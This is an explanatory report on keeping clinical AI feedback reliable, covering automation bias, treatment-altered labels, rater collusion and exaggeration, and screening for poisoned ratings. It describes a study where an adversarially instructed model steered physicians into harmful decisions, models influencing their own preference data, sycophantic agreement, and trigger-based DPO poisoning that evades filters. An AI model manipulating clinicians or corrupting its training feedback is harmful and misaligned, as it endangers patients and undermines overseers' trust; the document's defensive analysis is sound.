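The percentages cover 2,485 decision points. Clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the adversarial model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

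The paper is a preprint posted on medRxiv in October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to examine it. The experiment shows what a model can do when instructed to cause harm, but it doesn't measure how often hospital software behaves this way. Part of the gap in correct decisions may come from the help physicians received in the other condition.

Barrit and colleagues measured decisions but did not retrain a model on them, so the claim that steering would corrupt a model's training is an inference. It would require a hospital to store the steered decisions, or the same physicians' ratings of the AI, and use them to update the model. Many of the 141 physicians who noticed nothing would plausibly have given the model a normal rating, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended answers they hadn't picked. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) names the general process in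 which a language model influences its own preference data so that RLHF reinforces undesired behaviour.

Limits on voting would do little to prevent this kind of corruption, because each doctor could vote once, under her own name, and believe what she recorded. Someone at the vendor who could change the assistant's hidden instructions could make its advice mislead doctors into casting false votes, without altering the stored votes.

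A doctor and a model can also mislead each other unintentionally. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes a possible loop in which a clinician's mistaken assumption shapes the model's answer, and the confident answer then seems to confirm the assumption. A ward doctor might ask the drug-advice assistant, "I can restart metformin tonight, can't I?" If the assistant wrongly agrees and she gives the answer a thumbs-up, the system stores a positive rating for her own mistake.

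### When treatment changes the label

Hospitals often use a patient's outcome as the label for an earlier prediction. This avoids relying on a clinician's opinion, but acting on the prediction can change that outcome.

Suppose the hospital network also has a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one quarter it raises 200 alerts, and 100 are right, meaning that the patient would develop sepsis without early treatment. Its precision, the share of alerts that are right, is therefore 50%. Doctors treat all 200 patients and prevent 60 of the 100 cases. The records show sepsis in only 40 patients, so a developer who labels the other 160 alerts as false calculates a precision of 20%. If treatment prevented more cases, the calculated precision would be even lower, although the alerts would be just as accurate.

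These labels make the program look bad, and retraining on them could also harm patients. Suppose the 200 patients resemble one another and the program alerts doctors when it estimates a risk above 30%. After retraining, its estimate for such patients falls from 50% to 20%, and the alerts stop. If doctors don't spot the danger without an alert, 100 of the next 200 similar patients develop sepsis instead of 40. Another round of retraining would raise the estimate again, but only after 60 avoidable cases.

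Treatment decisions can also make a wrong prediction come true. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, consider a model that wrongly predicts a very ill patient will die. If doctors believe the prediction, they may give painkillers instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The hospital then records the prediction as correct, and the updated model is more likely to repeat the error.

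Adam and colleagues simulated this with intensive-care records covering more than two decades at one Boston hospital. In each new batch of patients, they found the survivors whose death the model had predicted and changed their labels to "died" with a probability that represented how far clinicians trusted the model. They then updated the model on the altered batch. In one test, the model started with a false positive rate of 20%, the share of survivors it wrongly predicted would die. When the simulated clinicians trusted the model fully, that rate kept rising as the updates went on.

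The area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of performance, hardly changed during this decline. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who dies a higher risk score than one who survives. If every patient's score rises but their order stays the same, AUC doesn't change, even as more survivors are wrongly predicted to die. Adam and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the false positive rate on data that the model's predictions haven't influenced.

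The false positive rate rose fastest when each update used only the newest batch of data, and slowest when it also used the original training set and every batch since. Retraining on the past year alone had worked well in earlier research on the same hospital's records, because the model adapted quickly after a change of software, but it was among the worst methods when the feedback loop was present. In a year-by-year test, a model never updated after 1997 outperformed one updated regularly on the altered labels.

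The simulation is a worst case in some respects. When the simulated clinicians fully trust the model, every patient who would have survived but whom the model predicts will die is recorded as a death. In reality, many patients would survive even if their doctor wrongly expected them to die. The effect was much smaller when the simulated clinicians were sceptical.

The X-ray reader is less exposed, because treatment doesn't change an image that already exists. But the network takes some of its labels from billing codes. If the model wrongly marks a shadow as pneumonia, a ward doctor may prescribe antibiotics, the billing staff may record pneumonia as the reason, and that code may then label the image as pneumonia in the next update.

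One model can also affect another model's data. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this problem in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. They used 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston, as Belli (2023) explains in *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings*. The simulations covered retraining a model after use, building a new model where an earlier one had already been in use, and running two models at once.

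Suppose that early treatment after the sepsis alerts also saves some patients' kidneys. A separate program that predicts kidney failure would learn from their records that such patients are at low risk. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, a press release about the study, includes a warning that a "model-eat-model world" now exists in hospitals.

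### Recording a judgement before showing the advice

The most direct protection against automation bias is a blind first read. The radiologist reads the film and saves her finding before the software displays the model's output. She can revise her finding afterwards, but the system stores the revision as a second entry and keeps the first.

In interviews for *Nothing works without the doctor*, a large proportion of physicians said they would rather assess the case themselves first and then use the system's recommendation to question their assessment. The dermatology study's finding about the order of advice also supports blind first reads. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording the clinician's and the model's preliminary judgements separately before either can influence the other, but presents this as a hypothesis that needs testing.

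Both judgements are worth keeping because the second is sometimes better. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their readings after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, their reasons were fairly evenly split between a finding they had overlooked, greater trust in the AI than in themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Training the network only on first reads would discard the corrections of overlooked findings.

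The stored entries help the network decide which films need another look:

| Blind first read | Model's output | Final read | What the network can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Use the label, since the two judgements were independent |
| Normal | Pneumonia | Normal | Use the label, but double-read a sample |
| Normal | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Ask a second radiologist, who hasn't seen the output, whether the shadow is there |
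| Pneumonia | Normal | Normal | Ask a second radiologist promptly, because the patient may go untreated |

If each blind first read adds 20 seconds, 20,000 films need about 111 extra hours a quarter. The network could require blind first reads for a random 10% of films, which would take about 11 hours, and label the rest as assisted readings so that developers can treat them with more caution. A rushed radiologist may enter "normal" on every film to reveal the model's answer. The network can look for first reads that take two or three seconds, but a radiologist who knows about the check can avoid it by waiting longer before entering an answer.

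A radiologist can also learn the model's assessment before the first read. If the X-ray reader moves suspicious films to the top of the list, the radiologist can infer from a film's position whether the model flagged it. Removing the priority order would delay urgent cases, so the network might instead draw its blind sample only from the routine list.

Radiologists may be uneasy about having their first reads stored, because the reads could include mistakes. The network could agree in advance that managers won't use first reads to discipline anyone, though it can't promise that a court will never ask for them.

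The method suits the drug-advice assistant less well, because doctors often ask it questions they can't answer themselves. A doctor could still type a short provisional plan, such as "check kidneys, then restart", before the assistant replies. For questions where a wrong answer could cause serious harm, a pharmacist who hasn't read the conversation could write an answer from the drug's official guidance and then judge the assistant's reply. Asking a new rater only to compare two of the assistant's answers may not be enough, because both might push the rater toward the same mistake.

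### Leaving some cases unassisted

The network can also hide the model's output on a random share of cases until the radiologist has signed her report. These unassisted reports give labels the model hasn't influenced. They also let the network measure automation bias by comparing how often radiologists agree with the model when they can see its answer and when they can't.

A sample of 400 films, or 2% of the quarter's total, is enough for a rough estimate. If the model disagrees with the unassisted report on 10% of films, a sample that size measures the rate to within about three percentage points. The disagreements include the radiologists' own mistakes, so the network should have a second reader check them. The software must pick the films at random, because radiologists might pick the easy ones.

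In an unassisted sample, the model's predictions stay consistent and the software only randomises whether the radiologist sees them. Adam and colleagues' argument against randomisation concerns decisions that contain an element of chance, so it does not apply here. They argue that clinicians would not accept randomisation because they would lose trust in a model that gave different predictions for two similar patients.

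The harder objection is that hiding good advice can hurt patients. In the respiratory-failure study that Axios describes, predictions from a model without deliberate bias raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, so hiding equally useful advice on 400 cases might cause about 12 extra errors. The deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, so hiding its advice on the same number of cases might prevent about 45 errors. A hospital can't be sure which of these its own model resembles unless clinicians read some cases without its advice.

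For most films, the network can avoid the dilemma by delaying the advice instead of withholding it. The radiologist signs her unassisted report, the model's output appears a moment later, and she can amend the report before anyone acts on it. The patient benefits from both the radiologist's judgment and the model's, and the main drawback is the extra time the radiologist spends. The network should exclude films where minutes matter, such as those from a resuscitation room, and record the exclusion, because the results won't apply to such films.

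### Separating the prediction from the effect of treatment

Having doctors read a sample of films without the system's advice doesn't solve the sepsis problem, where treatment changes the label. The network should at least record whether the doctor saw each alert, what treatment followed and when it began. A developer can then avoid counting an alert as a false alarm when the patient was treated and stayed well.

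Even a complete record can't identify the patients whom treatment saved. Of the 200 treated patients, 160 did not develop sepsis. In 60 of these cases treatment prevented it, and the other 100 patients were never going to develop it, but their records may look the same. If research shows what share of cases the treatment prevents, e, the network can still estimate the total:

cases without treatment = observed cases / (1 − e).

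With 40 observed cases and e at 0.6, this gives the correct figure of 100. But the estimate is sensitive to errors in e. Using 0.5 would give 80 cases and a precision of 40%, while using 0.7 would give about 133 cases and a precision of 67%. The formula also can't label individual patients, which retraining requires.

Patients whose doctors ignored the alert are a biased comparison group. Doctors are more likely to ignore an alert when the patient looks well, so sepsis would be rarer among these patients than it would have been among the treated patients had they not been treated. Where possible, a specialist could instead review test results from before treatment began, without seeing the alert, and judge whether sepsis was developing. This takes expert time, and early test results often leave the answer unclear.

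Silencing a random share of alerts would give the cleanest comparison, but the harm to patients would be hard to defend. If the network silenced 20 of the 200 alerts, 10 of those 20 patients would be on course for sepsis, and early treatment would have prevented 6 of those cases. A hospital that already has good evidence that the alerts work shouldn't do this just to get better training data. Collecting the data conflicts less with patient care before the program goes live, when the network can run it silently while doctors work as usual and compare its predictions with what happens. Some outcomes will still reflect treatment that doctors gave on their own judgement.

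Once the alerts are live, developers can compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold without silencing any more alerts. Patients with an estimated risk of 31% trigger an alert and those with 29% don't, although they are almost equally ill. If sepsis is clearly less common just above the threshold than just below it, the alerts are probably preventing cases, and the difference can be used to estimate how many. This comparison requires many patients close to the threshold, and it provides little information about those at much higher risk, whose labels treatment may distort most.

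## Collecting and combining ratings from several people

A blind first read keeps the model from influencing a doctor's answer, but the answer can still be careless, self-interested or wrong. The hospital network can reduce that risk by depending less on any one person. It can control who votes and on which cases, ask several people about the most important cases, and give more weight to people with good track records.

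### Who votes, and on which cases

Every check on raters depends on knowing which ratings came from the same person. Asking doctors to tap a staff badge before they rate would make it harder to submit ratings from a workstation that a colleague left logged in. The network could also keep patients' website ratings out of training until staff have confirmed that each account belongs to a real patient.

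A limit on votes per account restricts the damage one person can do. If each account gets at most 10 votes per drug per quarter, the ward doctor can move the metformin vote only from 32–8 to 32–18, and would need two more accounts to reverse the majority. The same limit would discard most of the votes from a kidney specialist who honestly rated 60 metformin answers. The network could instead keep all 60 and give each a sixth of the normal weight, so that together they count as 10.

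Random assignment already keeps the contracted rater from targeting metformin, but it may send a dermatologist a question about kidneys. The network could choose at random from only the doctors who know the subject, though a small pool makes two dishonest raters more likely to get the same case.

### Five opinions on one case

Suppose five doctors judge a case independently and each is right 90% of the time. The majority is then right 99.1% of the time. If two of the five agree to lie about the case, the majority is right only when all three honest doctors are, which happens 72.9% (0.9³) of the time, less often than a single honest doctor is right.

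Random assignment makes this kind of collusion harder. If the network picks five raters from a pool of 50 that includes two colluders, it assigns both to a given case 0.8% of the time. If it picks five from eight kidney specialists, two of them colluding, it assigns both 36% of the time. Raters also shouldn't see one another's votes before voting, because honest doctors may copy the colluders.

Collecting five ratings instead of one on all 10,000 preference pairs would take 40,000 extra judgements a quarter. Doing this only for 400 pairs on which a wrong answer could seriously harm a patient would take 1,600.

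### Hidden reference cases

The network can test raters by mixing reference cases, whose answers it has established independently, into their ordinary work. For the X-ray reader, these could be films whose findings a CT scan later confirmed. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that such questions need nearly certain answers and must look like the other questions, so that raters don't try harder on them than on the rest. They recommend using from a few tens to a hundred.

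A quick calculation supports that number. Suppose a careful doctor gets 95% of reference cases right, while a careless one clicks at random 40% of the time and so gets 77% right. With ten reference cases and a pass mark of nine, the careless doctor passes 29% of the time and the careful one fails 9% of the time. With 50 cases and a pass mark of 45, those figures fall to about 2% and 4%.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. They compared ordinary-looking reference questions with questions that gave an explicit instruction, such as to pick the first option. The ordinary-looking questions produced a larger gap in accuracy on the rest of the work between people who got every reference question right and people who missed at least one. Doctors may behave differently from paid online raters, but they too could easily spot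 a question that tells them what to click.

Paying a bonus for passing makes the test less informative. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that as the test becomes more precise, a rater can lower his effort to just above what passing requires and still expect the bonus. If his effort were fixed, the uncertainty about whether he passes would shrink exponentially with the number of questions, n. Because he adjusts his effort, it shrinks only about as fast as 1/√(n log n).

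To find suitable questions with little effort, Liu and colleagues used a reward model to select the pairs about which it was most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label for over 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. This method would be risky for a hospital that suspects its feedback is corrupted. A reward model that has learned something false about metformin could be certain of the wrong answer, and honest doctors would then fail the test. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts could filter the model's candidates, and a hospital should require that step.

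Suitable cases are harder to find for the drug-advice assistant because preference data typically lack a "true label", as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out. As a substitute, *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing a user one answer from a strong model and one from a weaker model, and using the user's choice as a signal of how carefully he rates. The network could pair the current assistant with a much older version, but a pharmacist who noticed that the older version was right about a rare drug interaction would be scored as less careful.

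Reference cases catch careless raters and people who lie about everything, but they won't catch someone who lies only about metformin unless some of the cases are about metformin.

### What adjudication changed

In adjudication, experts discuss a disputed case until they agree. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how much the results differ from those of a vote. Three retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can lead to loss of vision, on a five-step scale from none to proliferative. They first graded alone, then discussed every image they disagreed on until all three agreed. Of the 1,813 gradable images, 210 had a consensus grade of moderate or worse.

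| Who graded | Share of the 210 images graded moderate or worse |
|---|---|
| One retina specialist alone | 74.4% to 82.1% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 83.8% |
| Majority of the three retina specialists | 88.1% |

The specialists' majority missed 25 of the 210 images, and in 22 of those it found no disease. Overall, discussion changed 113 of the majority grades, 97 of them to a more severe grade. Small signs of disease tend to get lost in a vote because two specialists who overlook a tiny lesion outvote the one who spots it.

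A retina specialist also reviewed the 193 images where the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the consensus. The ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, in 36% of these images. Another 20% involved artifacts, such as dust on the lens, which can resemble disease. The discussions also revealed that some specialists had been applying a wider limit than others when deciding whether deposits near the centre of the retina counted as a sign of swelling. A vote would have hidden this difference, but discussion let them agree on one rule and regrade the affected images.

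The consensus came from the same three specialists, so the percentages measure how much discussion changed their minds, not how often they were right by an outside standard. A confident specialist may also have talked the others into a mistake. They discussed only images on which they had disagreed, so discussion couldn't correct the error when all three missed a lesion. The network should therefore send a few unanimous cases to adjudication along with the disputed ones.

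Adjudicating every image would cost too much. Krause and colleagues adjudicated only 3,737 development images, equal to 0.22% of the number they trained on, and used them to choose the model's settings. The AUC for detecting moderate or worse disease rose from 0.942 to 0.986, but they had also enlarged the training set, raised the image resolution and changed the network's architecture, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from adjudication. The benefit of adjudication for testing is clearer. Higher resolution raised the AUC for mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when they measured it against the adjudicated consensus. The gain was only slight when they used majority grades instead, and a developer might have dismissed it.

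### Learning how reliable each rater is

A majority vote treats every rater as equally reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates from patient records even when nobody knows the true answers. For yes-or-no labels on X-rays, the method works like this:

1. Take the majority vote on each film as a provisional answer.
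2. Compare each radiologist with the provisional answers. Estimate how often she says yes when there is pneumonia, how often she says yes when there isn't, and what share of films show pneumonia.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of pneumonia on each film, giving more weight to radiologists who make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

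Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. It starts with the prior odds of disease and, for each rater, multiplies the odds by the probability of that rater's answer if the patient has the disease, divided by its probability if the patient doesn't.

Suppose 30% of such patients have pneumonia. Two radiologists who are each 90% accurate disagree, and a third who is 60% accurate says yes. The majority says pneumonia, but the odds are

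(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.64,

which is a probability of about 39%. The two accurate radiologists cancel each other out, and the third is too unreliable to raise 30% very far. The network could store the label as 39% or ask for another reading.

Estimating separate error rates for sick and healthy patients matters when a disease is rare. If 90% of films are normal, a radiologist who always says "normal" is 90% accurate, but his answer is equally likely whether or not the patient is ill, so it doesn't change the odds of illness. The method can also learn from someone who is usually wrong, by counting his "yes" as evidence for "no".

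*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested this in a simulation with twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, and three ratings per item. Majority voting recovered 81.2% of the labels and Dawid-Skene 88.2%. When mediocre annotators replaced the two adversaries, the figures were 85.4% and 88.7%, so the adversaries lowered the share of labels recovered by about four points for majority voting and half a point for Dawid-Skene.

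*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) reports another comparison, in which every label from up to half of a dataset's annotators was corrupted. It compared Dawid-Skene with item-response models, which also account for how hard each item is. Dawid-Skene generally did better when few annotators were adversarial and worse when there were more. In both tests, the adversaries corrupted their answers throughout, which makes them easier to identify than a doctor who lies about one drug.

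The method also needs enough overlapping ratings. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a survey, puts the minimum on the order of MK² ratings for M raters and K possible answers, or roughly 200 for 50 doctors answering yes or no. That is a bare minimum, and the network can learn little about a doctor who has shared only six cases with colleagues. If every ward doctor rates answers only to her own questions, the network will have to set aside some cases for several doctors to judge.

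### When raters make the same mistake

Dawid-Skene assumes that each rater behaves consistently and that, among cases with the same true label, one rater's mistakes are independent of another's. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes that, under this model, the only feature of a case that affects a rater's answer is its true label. A rater would therefore be as likely to mislabel an obvious pneumonia as a subtle one, which is rarely true in medicine.

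When two radiologists consistently make the same mistake, the method can underrate a colleague who is right. Suppose 10 of 100 films show pneumonia and 20 others show an old scar that two radiologists always mistake for it. A third radiologist reads every film correctly. Because the first two always agree and the third often differs, the method estimates that 30 patients have pneumonia, that the first two radiologists never err, and that the third misses 20 cases. Repeating the steps increases the method's confidence in these wrong estimates.

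In a master's thesis, Torrance (1994) found the same pattern in methods of this kind. When some observers shared errors, the methods usually overestimated how common a disease was if it affected less than half of patients. They also underestimated those observers' error rates and overestimated the error rates of any independent observers. Torrance considered the danger greatest when a disease is rare and false positives are common, as in many screening programmes. CT-confirmed reference films of scars would help because the network could treat their true labels as known instead of letting the method infer them.

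Colluders can also exploit the weights. The two liars in the panel of five might answer carefully except on the cases they want to corrupt, and so earn an estimated accuracy of 97%. If the prior probability of disease is 50%, their joint vote multiplies the odds in favour of the lie by (0.97/0.03)², or about 1,045, while three honest doctors at 90% multiply the odds in favour of the correct answer by 9³, or 729. The weighted vote then gives the wrong answer even when all three honest doctors are right, although a simple majority vote would have given the correct one. Capping the weight of any one rater prevents this but makes the result somewhat less accurate when everyone is honest, and screening is still needed to find the colluders.

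Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, worked out how much extra raters can help when each one deviates somewhat from the ideal judgement. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the total loss over K comparisons is at best

√(K/M) + ω,

where M is the number of raters and ω is the largest total deviation of any rater's preference probabilities from the ideal ones. Adding raters shrinks only the first term. With 10,000 comparisons and four raters, it is 50. An average deviation of just half a percentage point makes ω 50 as well, so going from four raters to 100 would reduce the total only from 100 to 60. These numbers illustrate the formula and don't predict how a real assistant would perform. They do suggest that once a panel has several raters, correcting a habit they share may be worth more than recruiting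 others who have it.

### Doctors who exaggerate

A doctor can distort the combined result by exaggerating a real preference. Suppose a doctor at the kidney clinic slightly prefers answers that refer patients there, and would honestly choose them 60% of the time. If she knows that the network averages everyone's votes, she can choose them every time to pull the average further her way. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives the example of weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain more influence over a combined forecast.

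*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, in its model of standard anonymous RLHF, raters always get a better result by multiplying all their preferences by a number greater than 1 than by reporting them honestly. The larger the number, the better the result, so there is no best amount of exaggeration. In the Bradley-Terry model, tripling the score difference behind a 60% preference raises the preference to 77%, and multiplying the difference by ten raises it to 98%.

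Taking the median is an old remedy. Suppose five doctors say what percentage of a group of patients the assistant should refer, and their honest answers are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The mean and the median are both 40. If the last doctor says 100 instead of 60, the mean rises to 48 but the median stays at 40, so she gains nothing. But the median ignores how good each doctor's judgement is. Hao and Duan prove that, in their setting, it keeps losing accuracy at a steady rate because it never gives full credit to the most accurate person.

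Their own method gives all raters equal weight at first and adjusts the weights when the truth becomes known. They prove that each rater then does best by being honest, and that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Their main example is traffic, where road sensors later show whether a route was congested. A CT scan could similarly show whether some X-ray readings were correct, but no sensor can show which of two reasonable drug answers is better. The method also relies on raters caring about their future influence. A doctor who wants to get just one false answer into the model may be happy to lose her influence afterwards.

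### The price of strategyproof training

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result she likes better by misreporting her preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that existing methods for combining several people's preferences are not strategyproof. One of their examples is easy to adapt to the drug-advice assistant, with a specialist who cares only about how thoroughly an answer covers the kidneys and a ward doctor who cares only about how quickly she can act on it.

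| | Value to the specialist | Value to the ward doctor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, a method that maximises the total picks A. But the specialist can pretend to dislike answers that are quick to act on. This lowers his reported value for A to 0 and A's total to 0.5, so the method picks B. He gains 0.25 and the ward doctor loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

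Complete protection can also make the outcome much worse. According to a classic theorem, a voting rule that nobody can game must either always obey one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem to prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable total, or a tenth with ten doctors.

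One proposed compromise, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, with a margin of error, and takes the median across raters for each feature. It then picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable values within those margins. Raters can still gain by lying, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater, so collecting four times as many comparisons halves it. The guarantee requires that each rater's comparisons cover a wide range of possible answers and that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others. The second condition is doubtful in medicine, since a more thorough answer usually takes longer to read.

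*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also presents a method that gives partial protection by limiting how much a group can gain from misreporting.

The factor of k is probably less serious for a hospital than it sounds, because Kleine Buening and colleagues measure success by how well the model satisfies the raters. By that measure, the kidney clinic's wish for more referrals counts as much as anyone else's. A hospital cares about patients and doesn't have to satisfy a preference that serves only the clinic. For questions with a medically right answer, reference cases and adjudication are more useful than a fairer way to average opinions. Strategyproof methods matter more for differences in taste, such as how long the assistant's answers should be.

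### Rewarding honesty without an answer key

Peer prediction pays raters based on how their answers relate to other people's, so it can work when nobody knows the truth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a way to elicit honest subjective judgements and connects it to RLHF. The simplest version pays two raters when they agree, but then a doctor with an unusual opinion earns more by guessing the popular answer.

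Bayesian truth serum is meant to correct this. Each doctor gives her own answer and also predicts how many colleagues will give each answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose everyone expects 20% of doctors to choose "recheck the kidneys", and 30% do. That answer scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41, while the more popular answer scores ln(70/80), or about −0.13. Doctors tend to overestimate how many colleagues share their view, so each should expect her honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

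Honest rating is the best strategy under these schemes only if most other raters are honest. A group that agrees in advance on what to say can collect the reward without reading the cases. The payments might also encourage doctors to rush through more cases, or offend those who regard rating as part of their job.

Most of the evidence from clinicians is about combining answers given in good faith. Krause and colleagues studied adjudication with practising specialists, and researchers have used statistical methods to estimate individual anaesthetists' errors in judging whether patients are fit for surgery. The evidence on incentives comes from other sources. Liu and colleagues tested online workers, Hao and Duan used existing datasets, and Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs but no experiment on people. A hospital that wants to pay for honesty should try it on a small scale first, using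 reference cases to check whether the ratings improve.

### Outvoting the specialist who is right

Most of these methods favour answers that many people give, which is a problem when only one person knows the subject. Suppose a drug interaction is so rare that most ward doctors have learned the wrong rule about it. A specialist answers questions about it correctly 95% of the time, and four ward doctors are each correct 40% of the time. Even if their errors are independent, adding the four doctors and taking the majority answer lowers accuracy from 95% to 51%.

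Dawid-Skene doesn't solve this if it gives each doctor one set of error rates for all subjects. The ward doctors may be 90% accurate across ordinary questions and the specialist 92%, so any two ward doctors who agree would outweigh her. The network could estimate reliability separately for each subject, but rare subjects have too few ratings for that.

Letting the specialist decide alone would bring back the original danger, because the kidney clinic's doctors are both the experts on metformin and the people with a stake in referrals. A safer rule would let any specialist who disagrees remove a case from training and send it to adjudication, but not set the label. At least one adjudicator should come from another hospital and have no stake in the outcome. Each adjudicator should write down an answer and reasons before the discussion, because a junior doctor may otherwise defer to a senior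 one. If they still disagree after discussing the evidence, the network can record the case as unresolved and leave it out of the next update.

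## Screening for suspicious feedback

Many of the hospital network's ratings come from one doctor judging an answer to her own question, so there is often no other rating to check hers against. Screening software looks for other signs of trouble, such as a rating's timing, its disagreement with a model or its effect on training. Honest feedback can show any of these signs, so a flag justifies reviewing a rating but doesn't prove it false.

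### Watching the accounts

The simplest screens check for bursts of votes, near-identical questions, and accounts that always vote together from one workstation, without examining the medical content. They would catch a ward doctor who used her colleagues' logins to cast 25 votes in an evening, but not one who spread the votes over three months. They would also flag an honest doctor who saves up her ratings and enters them all on Friday afternoon.

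Some of the most detailed tests of such screens concern Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by visitors' votes on pairs of anonymous answers. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated an attack in which people vote to push one model up the ranking. In a crude version, they abstained whenever neither answer came from that model. Suspending accounts after 100 identical votes in a row removed 80% of the gain, but attackers could avoid the check by varying those votes at random.

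A more general screen estimates how likely an account's votes would be if they came from an ordinary user. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) flags an account if fewer than 1% of simulated ordinary accounts look as unusual. Suppose ordinary doctors side with the majority 80% of the time. A doctor who does so in only 10 of 20 cases would be flagged, because an ordinary doctor would have about a 0.3% chance of siding with the majority in so few cases.

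This test caught attackers who voted at random on other models, but those who copied the site's public ranking avoided it easily. In the vote-rigging simulations, mixing in about 20% normal votes cut a similar detector's accuracy to 20%, and the attackers lost less than 15% of their gain. The ward doctor could also hide false votes among normal ones. If she casts 25 false votes on metformin and sides with the majority in her other 131, she agrees with it 84% of the time, more often than an honest colleague.

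The website's operators could publish a slightly altered ranking, so that anyone who copies it stands out, but this also misleads honest readers. A hospital can instead hide vote totals from voters. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) suggests looking for voters who always help one model, and a hospital can similarly look for doctors whose votes always favour the same drug or clinic. This pattern is also hard to see when a group splits the false votes among its members or each person casts only a few.

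### Comparing ratings with a model

Other screens examine the rating itself. The network could use another company's language model to judge each preference pair, then flag the doctors' votes that disagree with it. This would catch some careless clicks, but the outside model may be wrong about a rare drug or lack the hospital's own guidelines. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a language-model judge and three detectors of unusual text on poisoned training examples. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, because they looked like ordinary, relevant text.

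The network can also screen votes with the model being trained. The model's loss on a vote measures how badly it predicts that vote. If the model scores answer A 1.39 above answer B, a vote for A has a loss of 0.22 and a vote for B has a loss of 1.61. A high-loss filter discards the votes with the highest losses, on the assumption that false votes are rare and contradict the rest.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, tested this assumption on models with 7 billion parameters. They selected 5% of the preference pairs by one of three methods, flipped the labels, and added a trigger to the questions. Discarding the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned pairs under all three methods. Discarding low-loss pairs caught about 60% of them under one method but worked poorly under the other two. Perhaps the model had learned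 the trigger so well that some poisoned pairs were easy to predict. A hospital can't know in advance whether to discard the high-loss or the low-loss pairs.

Two other filters also failed. They looked for poisoned pairs that stood out in the model's internal representations or in the gradients, which are the changes each pair pushes the model to make. The only gradient clusters that were mostly poison held one to five pairs each. The filters came from research on image classifiers, and the attackers had not designed the poison to evade them.

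With the trigger, poisoning 0.5% of the pairs could be enough for these attacks, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues estimate that an attack without one may need as much as 25%. For the drug-advice assistant, an odd phrase that keeps appearing in one doctor's questions may therefore be a better warning sign than an unusual loss.

### Estimating what one rating changes

An influence estimate measures how much one rating changes a prediction that the network cares about. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the rating, but doing that 10,000 times would take far too long. Influence functions approximate the result from a single trained model:

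influence of a rating = −g(reference) · H⁻¹ g(rating).

Here g(rating) and g(reference) are the gradients of the model's loss on the rating and on a set of trusted reference pairs, and H describes how the training loss curves around the trained model. A positive result means that giving the rating more weight would make the model worse on the reference pairs.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. In one test they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another 4.17% to favour flattering ones. Influence estimates distinguished flipped labels from unflipped ones with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods. At equal false-alarm rates, they also caught more flipped labels than GPT-4o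 or Gemini 1.5 Pro, by margins of 5.3% to 25.6%.

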